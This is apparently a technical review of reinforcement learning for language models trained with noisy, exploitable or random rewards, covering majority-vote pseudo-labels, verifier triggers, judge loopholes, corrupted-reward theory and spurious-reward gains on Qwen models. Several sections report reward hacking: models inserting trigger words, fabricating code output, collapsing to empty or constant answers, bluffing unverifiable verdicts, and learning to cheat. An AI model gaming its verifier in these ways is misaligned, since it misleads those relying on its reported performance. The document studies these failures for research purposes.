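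Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions without the true answers raised its score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. Its MATH-500 score was close to that of a model trained on the true answers to the same questions. On the science questions of GPQA, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

At the start of the AIME run, only 37 percent of the labels were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were. A wrong label affects a whole question, but it causes a reward error only when it leads to an answer being graded incorrectly. The untrained model's wrong answers were widely scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6 percent of the total, so most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and correctly got 0. All the reward errors fell on the 63 percent of questions with wrong labels, where about one reward in eight was wrong.

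Zuo and colleagues see this high reward accuracy as one reason the method works, but it is a weaker explanation than it seems. The untrained model solved about 13 percent of the problems, so a checker that rejected every answer would have been right about 87 percent of the time and taught the model nothing. When a question's label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong, so the update favours a wrong answer no matter how many of the zero rewards are correct.

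The gains must therefore come either from correctly labeled questions, through learning that carries over to other questions, or from habits that help on every question. One such habit may be finishing the answer within the limit of 3,072 tokens. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the average answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, while accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose by only 16.8 points, which fits the method's reliance on what the model already knows.

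### How majority voting collapses

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a different answer may win by chance in a small sample. Sampling more answers addresses only the second cause.

If the model's most common answer is wrong, training on majority votes makes it more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that if the same answer wins every vote, its probability converges to 1. In their analysis, a penalty of weight β keeps each round's policy close to the previous one, and training a round to its optimum multiplies the winning answer's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1, "6/11" would go from 3 in 8 answers to 97 percent of answers in four rounds. Real training moves the policy in the same direction,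 but only part of the way to the optimum in each round.

In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics questions, training on rewards from voting at first matched or beat training on true labels. Then the reward from the vote kept rising while its accuracy and the test scores fell. In one run, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions.

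Rahman and colleagues saw the same thing with 1,024 questions and 16 votes each. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it ended its answers with 0 regardless of the question. In one answer, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as the result. Because all the answers agreed, they all got the full reward. When votes set the key, a model can change it to whatever answer is easiest to repeat, whereas with a fixed wrong key it can learn only that key's answers.

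Average accuracy can stay level or rise for a while even as a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Gupta and Joshi report that *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this in three models, which together lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on problems it already solved some of the time.

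A small amount of outside checking helps a lot. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an external tool to check answers before the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39 percent of the answers the tool approved were right, yet giving those answers extra weight beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. They also describe an experiment in which true labels for 20 percent of the questions prevented collapse when the experimenters chose the questions deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

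## Errors a model can learn to trigger

A wrong answer key rewards one wrong answer to one question, but some verifier errors can reward wrong answers to every question. These errors depend on a feature that any answer can have, such as a word, an opening phrase or the lack of any solution. Training makes such a feature more common, as it did with the "Thought process:" opener in the dice example, and the more common the feature becomes, the faster it spreads. A verifier can therefore have a very low error rate at the start of training and end up accepting almost everything the model writes.

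### Rewarding a word in arithmetic problems

Egashira and colleagues built such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. Their models trained on sums of three to six decimal numbers for 500 steps, with four answers per question and no question repeated. In some runs the verifier also accepted any answer containing a chosen word, "Certainly" or "python". The table gives the percentage of 500 new sums that the models then solved at the first attempt, by the correct verifier:

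| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The models learned a style of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they began an ordinary worked solution with the word and mostly did the arithmetic correctly. But accuracy stalled once the verifier accepted every answer, because every answer then earned the same reward. Qwen could still solve 90.0 percent of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0 percent after training on correct rewards, so its reliability had fallen more than its ability. With "python", the models wrote code that they could not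 run and made up its output. The pattern was the same across three runs of each main experiment and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

A verifier with a lower error rate can also do more damage. Performance plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but left the models worse off, especially OLMo, probably because it taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

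### What decides whether a trigger spreads

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage: the average advantage, under the correct verifier, of the answers that contain it. It is positive if those answers are right more often than other answers to the same questions. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

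| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with right answers lead to a plateau, whether they are common or rare at the start. Phrases associated with wrong answers lead to collapse if they are common at the start and mostly disappear if they are rare.

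The last two phrases are useful to compare because their conditional advantages are almost equal. Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 sums right, but only 15 percent right when it uses either phrase, which is roughly what a conditional advantage of −0.13 implies. "Reason step by" appears in 128 answers, of which 19 are right and 109 wrong, so the verifier rewards 309 answers, 35 percent of them wrong. "Let me verify" appears in 59 answers, of which 9 are right and 50 wrong, so the verifier rewards 250 answers, 20 percent of them wrong. At the start, J is 0.86 for the first phrase and 0.94 for the second. Random errors at those rates would barely slow training, but the errors triggered by the first phrase ruined the model.

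Egashira and colleagues suggest that a rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage fades because the true reward does not reinforce it. This is incomplete, because the faulty verifier rewards the phrase every time it appears. A better explanation is that the phrase has to spread before the model learns arithmetic. Using the phrase raises the model's expected reward by 0.8 when it gets 20 percent of sums right, but by only 0.1 when it gets 90 percent right. The more common phrase also has more chances to spread early on, since it appears in 42 percent of groups of four answers, against 22 percent for the rarer one.

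The same reasoning explains the results when the trigger earned a false reward only some of the time. When "python" earned one 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When it earned one half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as fast as with correct rewards. A trigger that works half the time raises the model's expected reward only while the model solves fewer than half the sums without it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on the correct verifier, not on how often the trigger works.

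They also summarise the rule as the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency, but this product doesn't match the results for the four phrases well. It is −0.008 for "let me verify", which did best, and −0.017 for "reason step by", which did worst, while the two phrases with positive products came in between. It is therefore more useful to consider the two factors separately.

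Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar contest in which the exploit is a claim that nobody can check. A model reads a program and reports either that it is correct, which always earns b, or that it is buggy, which earns r if the model supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, a model that finds such an input with probability p earns pr on average by trying and b by reporting that the program is correct, so trying should win when pr > b. For a small Qwen coding model with p = 0.735, r has to be at least 1.36 times b.

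In tests of this rule on seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in bluffing. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. On one logic task with pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with a real checker moved towards bluffing, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honest answers. In four control runs, the honest verdict was rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, and all four collapsed. The two rewards had the same average at the start, but only the checker's reward rose as the model improved. Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused a different failure. At pr/b = 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

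### Judges that accept near-empty answers

Language-model judges have such triggers even when no one has planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 percent of the model's outputs turned into a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. In another experiment, with a judge that answered only yes or no, 5 of 10 training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty answers. The collapsed runs were stuck within about 170 steps. The ten runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance can determine whether a model finds the error.

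*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates the chance of a false reward before training by combining how often the model produces a trigger with how often the judge accepts it. If 4 percent of answers contain the trigger and the judge accepts a tenth of those, the paper's training set-up yields about one false reward per step. Judges differ widely in how often they accept triggers. One Qwen judge accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 84.7 percent of problems, while another accepted no tested string on more than 1.5 percent.

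Models do not exploit every natural error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps on a standard set of programming exercises, either with the original unit tests, which miss some bugs, or with repaired tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps in the original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. Each gap lets a specific wrong program pass one exercise, so learning that program does not help the model pass other exercises.

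Whether a model learns to trigger an error also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model in the arithmetic experiments never wrote "python", so rewarding the word had no effect. Gupta and Joshi also describe six models trained on worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama 3.1 8B and the others rarely or never cheated.

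### When accepted errors outgrow right answers

Moya and colleagues derived a condition for accepted errors to gain on right answers. Their analysis assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a right answer, and it replaces sampled updates with the exact gradient. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which to move the parameters to make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows exactly when

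$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also makes the model favour accepted errors over right answers. The second term comes from the accepted errors. It is never negative and increases with their share, so q tends to grow faster as it gets larger.

In their simulations, a policy that started with q = 0.1 kept improving, one that started at 0.3 improved and then got worse, and one that started at 0.5 got worse throughout. They also trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. They first taught the model to give accepted wrong answers as often as correct ones. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

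### What a learner can recover from corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that a learner that knows its rewards may be wrong can't allow for this without further assumptions. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function turns the first into the second. One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race.

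The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. The worst-case regret of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, which removes any link between observed and true rewards.

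An agent can fail badly even when only a few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most 2 of 100 states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can move freely between states and stay wherever it likes. An agent that maximises observed reward still loses 0.99 of a possible 1 per step, because the state with the highest observed reward is corrupt. An agent that treats the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones does just as badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

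Quantilisation, which chooses at random among the states with high observed rewards, does better than always choosing the state with the highest. With 2 corrupt states in 100, its loss is at most 1 − (1 − √0.02)² ≈ 0.26 per step. Training that keeps reinforcing the highest-scoring answers loses this protection.

Richer feedback can remove the problem. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt reward against. Everitt and colleagues also considered agents that can learn about one state while in another, for example from occasional careful evaluations by a person. If at most k states give corrupt information, such an agent can recover a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or by majority vote over observations from more than 2k different states. It can then learn to act almost optimally in the long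 run.

The majority vote requires the corruption to depend on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor in one room. A language-model judge's errors usually depend on the answer it is judging. Several judges with the same blind spot will outvote any that are correct, so for exploitable errors the safe source of information is the more useful of the two conditions.

### When an adversary corrupts some episodes

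Policy gradients can tolerate deliberate corruption if it stays within a fixed share of the training data. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary that knows the algorithm, watches training and can change the rewards and next states in a share ε of episodes. For any algorithm, however, there is a task on which, with probability at least 1/4, the final policy falls short of the best one by ε/(2(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount on future rewards.

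They also showed that the natural policy gradient has some robustness without any modification. If the corrupted rewards stay between 0 and 1, then with enough samples its expected shortfall is at most of the order of

$$W\sqrt{\frac{|A|\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

|A| is the number of actions, and κ measures how poorly the starting states cover those that the best policy visits. W is the limit on the size of the weights in the linear formula assumed to predict long-run reward. Because of the square root, cutting the corruption to a quarter halves the bound on the loss.

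The guarantee is often too weak to use. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and the other quantities set to 1, the formula gives 100, which is the most that any policy could earn. The formula is more informative for a one-step task, where it gives 0.1, but for a language model |A| would be the number of possible answers, so the guarantee would be weak again.

If the corrupted rewards can be arbitrarily large, the plain method has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues' filtered version discards episodes with an unusually large effect on the update, and its shortfall grows as the fourth root of ε. They tested it on six simulated robot tasks, using an attack that reversed the rewards in 1 percent of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. TRPO, an unfiltered predecessor of PPO, failed on all six tasks, while the filtered method did about as well as it did without an attack.

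With a multiplier of 64, the average reward is still 0.99 − 0.64 = 0.35 times the clean reward, so the extra variance must cause part of the failure. The average changes sign at a multiplier of 99, and at 100 the simulated cheetah trained without filtering learned to run backwards. On the hardest task, TRPO handled multipliers of up to 4.

Verifier scores between 0 and 1 rule out such extreme values, but exploitable errors violate the other condition, that the share of corrupted data is fixed. By about step 50, the arithmetic verifier that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer, so a guarantee for small ε no longer helped.

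### Whether the model can find the error

Across the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the harm from a verifier error depended less on how often it occurred than on whether the model could find and reproduce it. They conclude that the kind of error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate determines how severe that outcome is. The arithmetic experiments support this most clearly because they changed only the trigger. But the rate still matters, since rewarding the "python" trigger half as often prevented the collapse.

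The survey also notes that some central results rest on a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge. It found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Researchers usually measure a verifier's errors on a fixed set of answers, although the model's answers change as it trains. For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the survey found audits of the verifiers but no training studies.

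Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap to be the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO. Moya and colleagues' condition applies to plain policy gradients. Bottman and Oblomkov analyse a GRPO step directly, but only for a choice between two verdicts, and in a version that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

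## Mathematics gains from random rewards

A random reward gives a model no guidance, since J is zero, and no model can learn to trigger it, because nothing in the answer affects it. In 2025, researchers trained language models on such rewards, and one model's score on a standard mathematics test rose by more than 20 points. Judging whether that model got better at mathematics requires knowing what it could score before training and whether it had already seen the test questions.

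### Six rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that its developers had specialised in mathematics. They used GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each step sampled 16 answers to each of 64 competition questions and made eight updates from the resulting 1,024 answers. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500 at the first attempt. After 300 steps, the gains were:

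| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | it matches the right answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| One example | it matches the right answer to the only training question | 26.0 | 75.4 |
| Incorrect labels | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5 |
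| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format only | it puts something in a box as its final answer | 13.8 | 63.2 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct labels. (The "incorrect" labels were not all incorrect, as Zhu and Kang later found.)

When answers were rewarded at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, accuracy did not change. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 questions in each step had any rewarded answer, and the answers to the other questions produced no update.

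The sizes of the gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by co-author Nathan Lambert, lists figures from an earlier version in which the format reward gained 19.8 points and the random reward 15.8, the reverse of the order in the table. The ranking also depends on when training stops. At step 150, the format run scored 71.4 percent and the random run 65.0 percent. With 500 questions, sampling error is about 2 points.

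Replications gave mixed results. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model using GRPO with random rewards, and its score rose with one random seed and fell with another. Chen and colleagues point out that this replication used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, different training questions and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains across several seeds in their own setup.

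### Other models and newer questions

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine more models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same family, also gained from random rewards, but only after about 100 steps. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

Models from other families mostly did not benefit. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0 percent, gained 15.5 points from correct labels and little from the other rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 7 points from informative rewards such as correct labels, and stayed flat or got worse with the rest. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods, majority voting on the test questions and training on a single example, and found the same difference between Qwen and the other families, with few exceptions.

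The age of the test questions mattered too. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct labels and 10.2 from random rewards. On AIME 2025, which was written after all these models were released, correct labels kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Even the largest of those changes is between one and two questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions were less similar to Qwen's pretraining data, so training with uninformative rewards had little to draw out.

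### What the untrained model could already do

The gain of 21.4 points is measured from a starting score of 49.4 percent, which depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note by the Spurious Rewards team that accompanied the paper, reports that placing a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before the question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points. Training on random rewards raised the score by only 2 points more than that.

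Other changes to the prompt also helped. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The developers had pretrained this model on text without such markers, so the template was unfamiliar to it. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6 percent with the template, close to the original 49.4, and 72.2 percent without it.

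The last two columns of the table below show the gain over each untrained score. After training, the scores were 70.8 percent with random rewards and 78.5 percent with correct labels.

| How the untrained model received the question | Score | Implied gain, random rewards | Implied gain, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default prompt | 49.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| Default replaced by "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
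| Prompt from a reproducibility study | 61.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Reply forced to open with "Let's solve this using Python" | 64.4 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| Placeholder Latin | 68.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| No chat template | 72.2 | −1.4 | 6.3 |

The lower rows slightly overstate the untrained model's performance because the table uses a meaningless prompt that worked, and Shao and colleagues note that others did not always help. But the pattern doesn't depend on that row. The checker's failure to find final answers could account for only about 5 of the 19.4 points, since the share of answers it could read rose from 78.9 percent with the default prompt to 84.1 percent with the placeholder.

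Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made the same criticism of seven popular papers, including this one. They compared each paper's starting scores with the model developers' figures or with standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they cite a standardised score of 64.3 percent instead of 49.4, and two other projects report 63.6 and 64.8. From a starting score of 64.3, the random reward adds 6.5 points and the format reward subtracts 1.

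A reader commenting on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a forum post of the same critique, objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to the trained models too, in which case the gains would survive. The critics conceded that they had not re-evaluated the trained models because, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the weights. They still argued that if changing the evaluation settings alone can raise accuracy this much, it is unclear that reinforcement learning has improved the model's reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers offer insufficient evidence, not that they are wrong.

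The evidence suggests that the objection mostly fails for this model. Shao and colleagues also trained it with several prompts. The runs with three of them, including the default, ended at similar scores despite starting up to 14 points apart. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the version its developers had tuned for conversation, scored 82.2 percent with the chat template and 83.6 percent without it. Training therefore seems to remove the sensitivity to the prompt, so a better prompt would help a trained model much less.

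This may also explain part of the difference between model families. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 38.8 percent with its template and 43.6 percent without it, so training had little lost performance to recover.

### Leaked test questions

A better prompt reveals abilities the model already had, but it doesn't explain them. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. To test this, they gave models the first 60 percent of each question, with no chat template, counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word, and checked whether they reached the right answer from the partial question.

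| Test | Rest reproduced exactly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rest reproduced exactly, Llama3.1-8B | Qwen's accuracy, full question | Qwen's accuracy, 60% of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 53.0% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% |

Qwen reproduced over half of the MATH-500 questions and none of the questions from the two newest tests. On AIME 2024, it solved 4 of the 30 questions whether it saw the whole text or only the first 40 percent, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised questions. The tests on which random rewards produced large gains all show signs of leakage, and the gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, which shows none.

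Llama3.1-8B is a useful comparison for reproducing text but not for answering questions. It answered only 2.4 percent of the partial MATH-500 questions correctly, but it solved only 1.6 percent of the full ones without a template. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.6 percent on full questions to 15.0 percent on partial ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

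Lambert had suspected that Qwen trained on copies of test questions with different numbers, a weaker form of leakage. Shao and colleagues had noticed that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, but stopped writing code, its usual method, when they retold a question as a different story. The exact reproductions that Wu and colleagues found suggest that the original wording had also leaked.

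Leakage alone doesn't explain why training raised the score, since the model had memorised the questions before training began. The most plausible explanation is that the default prompt kept the model from using much of what it knew, including memorised answers, and that training on almost any reward made this knowledge easier to reach. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and traces a switch to recalling memorised answers. However, it counts every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a better response to the prompt would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

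### Arithmetic that no model has seen

To see whether random rewards help without leakage, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of 5 steps and 700 problems of 10 steps, and tested it each time on 300 other problems of the same length.

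Many of the answers are long decimals, so the model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The correct reward was therefore a score between 0 and 1 for closeness. For an answer a and a right answer b, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 200, an answer of 210 loses the full 0.5 for absolute error and 0.025 for relative error, and earns 0.475.

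With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains on 5-step problems but none on 10-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains to the model learning the answer format. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never exceeded the best of its own 16 attempts from before training.

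Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised test questions caused the gains on MATH-500. The arithmetic test supports that explanation but doesn't rule out others, because it changes the type of problem as well as removing the leak. Random rewards might make a model use a generally useful method for word problems more often, and that method might not help with long sums. AIME 2025 is a better test of this, because its questions are new but of the same type as older competition questions. The small gains there are evidence against a large general improvement, but 30 questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

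Wu and colleagues also compared the wording of the model's answers before and after training, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. After training on random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.25 on the 5-step arithmetic. They interpret the high overlap as a sign of recalled text. This evidence is weak because the overlap on MATH-500 was also high (0.56) after training on correct rewards, and two written solutions to the same word problem may well share more wording than two long calculations.

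### Gains in other strong models

Chen and colleagues dispute the leakage explanation. They gave random rewards to a version of Llama-8B already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. In one run without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score dropped. This model and the larger QwQ-32B also made early gains when trained on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress in 20 passes through those problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little even on the easier training set, although it may also have seen the test questions.

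They conclude that a model's starting strength, relative to the difficulty of the questions, determines whether it gains. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, similarly trace conflicting results about reinforcement learning to how well the model matches the task.

These experiments show that the effect is not confined to Qwen. They are much weaker evidence that it occurs without leakage, because the main comparison still used MATH-500, and Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show contamination on that test. Their argument that the training questions do not appear among Qwen's listed training sources is sound, but it does not address the problem Wu and colleagues identified in the test questions. Training a strong model on random rewards and testing it on new competition questions would better show whether the effect depends on leakage.

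### What a random reward says about tolerance

Random rewards contain no signal, so the gain must come from side effects of the algorithm, such as clipping, acting on abilities the model already has. These results therefore do not show that a model can learn from a verifier that is wrong 30 percent of the time. That requires extracting a weak signal from noisy rewards, as in the experiments with flipped rewards.

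A run on random rewards is a useful control, like the one Li and colleagues recommended for offline agents. In this set-up, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points and correct labels raised it by 29.1, so only 7.7 points depended on the rewards being right. If a noisy verifier raised the score by 25 points, it would have kept 3.6 of those 7.7 points, or 47 percent. Without the control, it would seem to have kept 86 percent of the benefit. The control should include several seeds, because runs with random rewards vary widely, and a sensible prompt, because a poor one can lower the untrained model's score.

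The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families. Shao and colleagues also changed how they describe their main result. In June 2025, they described rewards that elicit strong mathematical reasoning. They kept that phrase in their revised abstract of February 2026, but ended it with a warning that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

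Correct rewards still matter. Only they clearly improved OLMo2-7B and produced steady gains on the new arithmetic problems. They also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 6 points above its best untrained score on MATH-500, while no other reward in the first table raised it more than about 4 points above that score.

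## How a random reward can change a model

Training on coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, although such training should have no effect on average. Because the toss is independent of the answer, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, so by Williams's theorem the expected update is also zero.

The theorem doesn't rule out a systematic effect from random rewards, for two reasons. First, it covers only the plain policy gradient. GRPO's clipped objective is a different function, and its average update need not be zero. Second, the theorem concerns the average change in the parameters, not in the score. A model that solves a tenth of the problems can lose at most 10 points to a random change but could gain 50, so random changes could raise the score on average. If the update is biased, every run should move in the same direction, rather than scatter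 as expected from chance alone.

A random reward doesn't improve a model just because most of the model's answers are already good. Most of the answers a coin toss rewards will be good, but so will most of the answers it doesn't reward, and GRPO gives those a negative advantage. As Shao and colleagues point out, the two effects cancel.

### What clipping leaves behind

GRPO applies PPO's clipping to each token (a word or part of one), using the ratio R of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. In Shao and colleagues' training, each step made eight updates, each on a different batch of answers. Clipping does nothing on the first batch because every ratio is 1. That update changes the model, which shifts the ratios for later batches before training reaches them. The coin tosses for those later answers had almost no effect on that shift.

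With a clipping limit of 0.2, these pushes on a token remain:

| Ratio R | Answers with a positive advantage | Answers with a negative advantage | Average effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Push it up | No push | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Push it up | Push it down | None |
| Above 1.2 | No push | Push it down | Down |

Write A for the advantage, ε for the limit and μ for the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. Because the advantages average to zero, the negative ones contribute exactly −μ. The expected gradient for a token is then

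$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}+\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R<1-\epsilon\\ \;\;0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon\le R\le 1+\epsilon\\ -\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

For 16 answers and a fair coin, μ is about 0.48, so the average update is not zero. It pulls tokens that have left the clipping range back towards that range.

So far this only keeps the model near its previous state. Shao and colleagues explain why clipping would favour what the model already prefers by comparing a likely token with an unlikely one. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down. A token with probability 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. They argue that, over many steps, the probabilities of likely tokens can drift upwards while those of unlikely tokens stay where they are.

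The example leaves out the competing tokens. Suppose the token at 0.85 has a single rival at 0.15. The rival's clipping limits are 0.12 and 0.18, so clipping starts to act when the likely token rises above 0.88 or falls below 0.82. Those two limits are equally far from 0.85, but the likely token's logit has to rise by 0.26 to reach the upper one and fall by only 0.22 to reach the lower one, so the token has slightly more room to rise than to fall. The derivation therefore supports a bias towards the old policy more clearly than a bias towards its favourite outputs.

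*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) proves that clipped GRPO can improve a model with no rewards, but its proof covers a set-up that fixes every advantage at 1 and penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model. Shao and colleagues used no such penalty, and their advantages averaged zero.

### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, or they enlarged the batch or sampled fewer answers so that each set of answers produced a single update. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training, and so did the score. Without it, that probability stayed about the same, and the runs showed no reliable gain over 650 steps.

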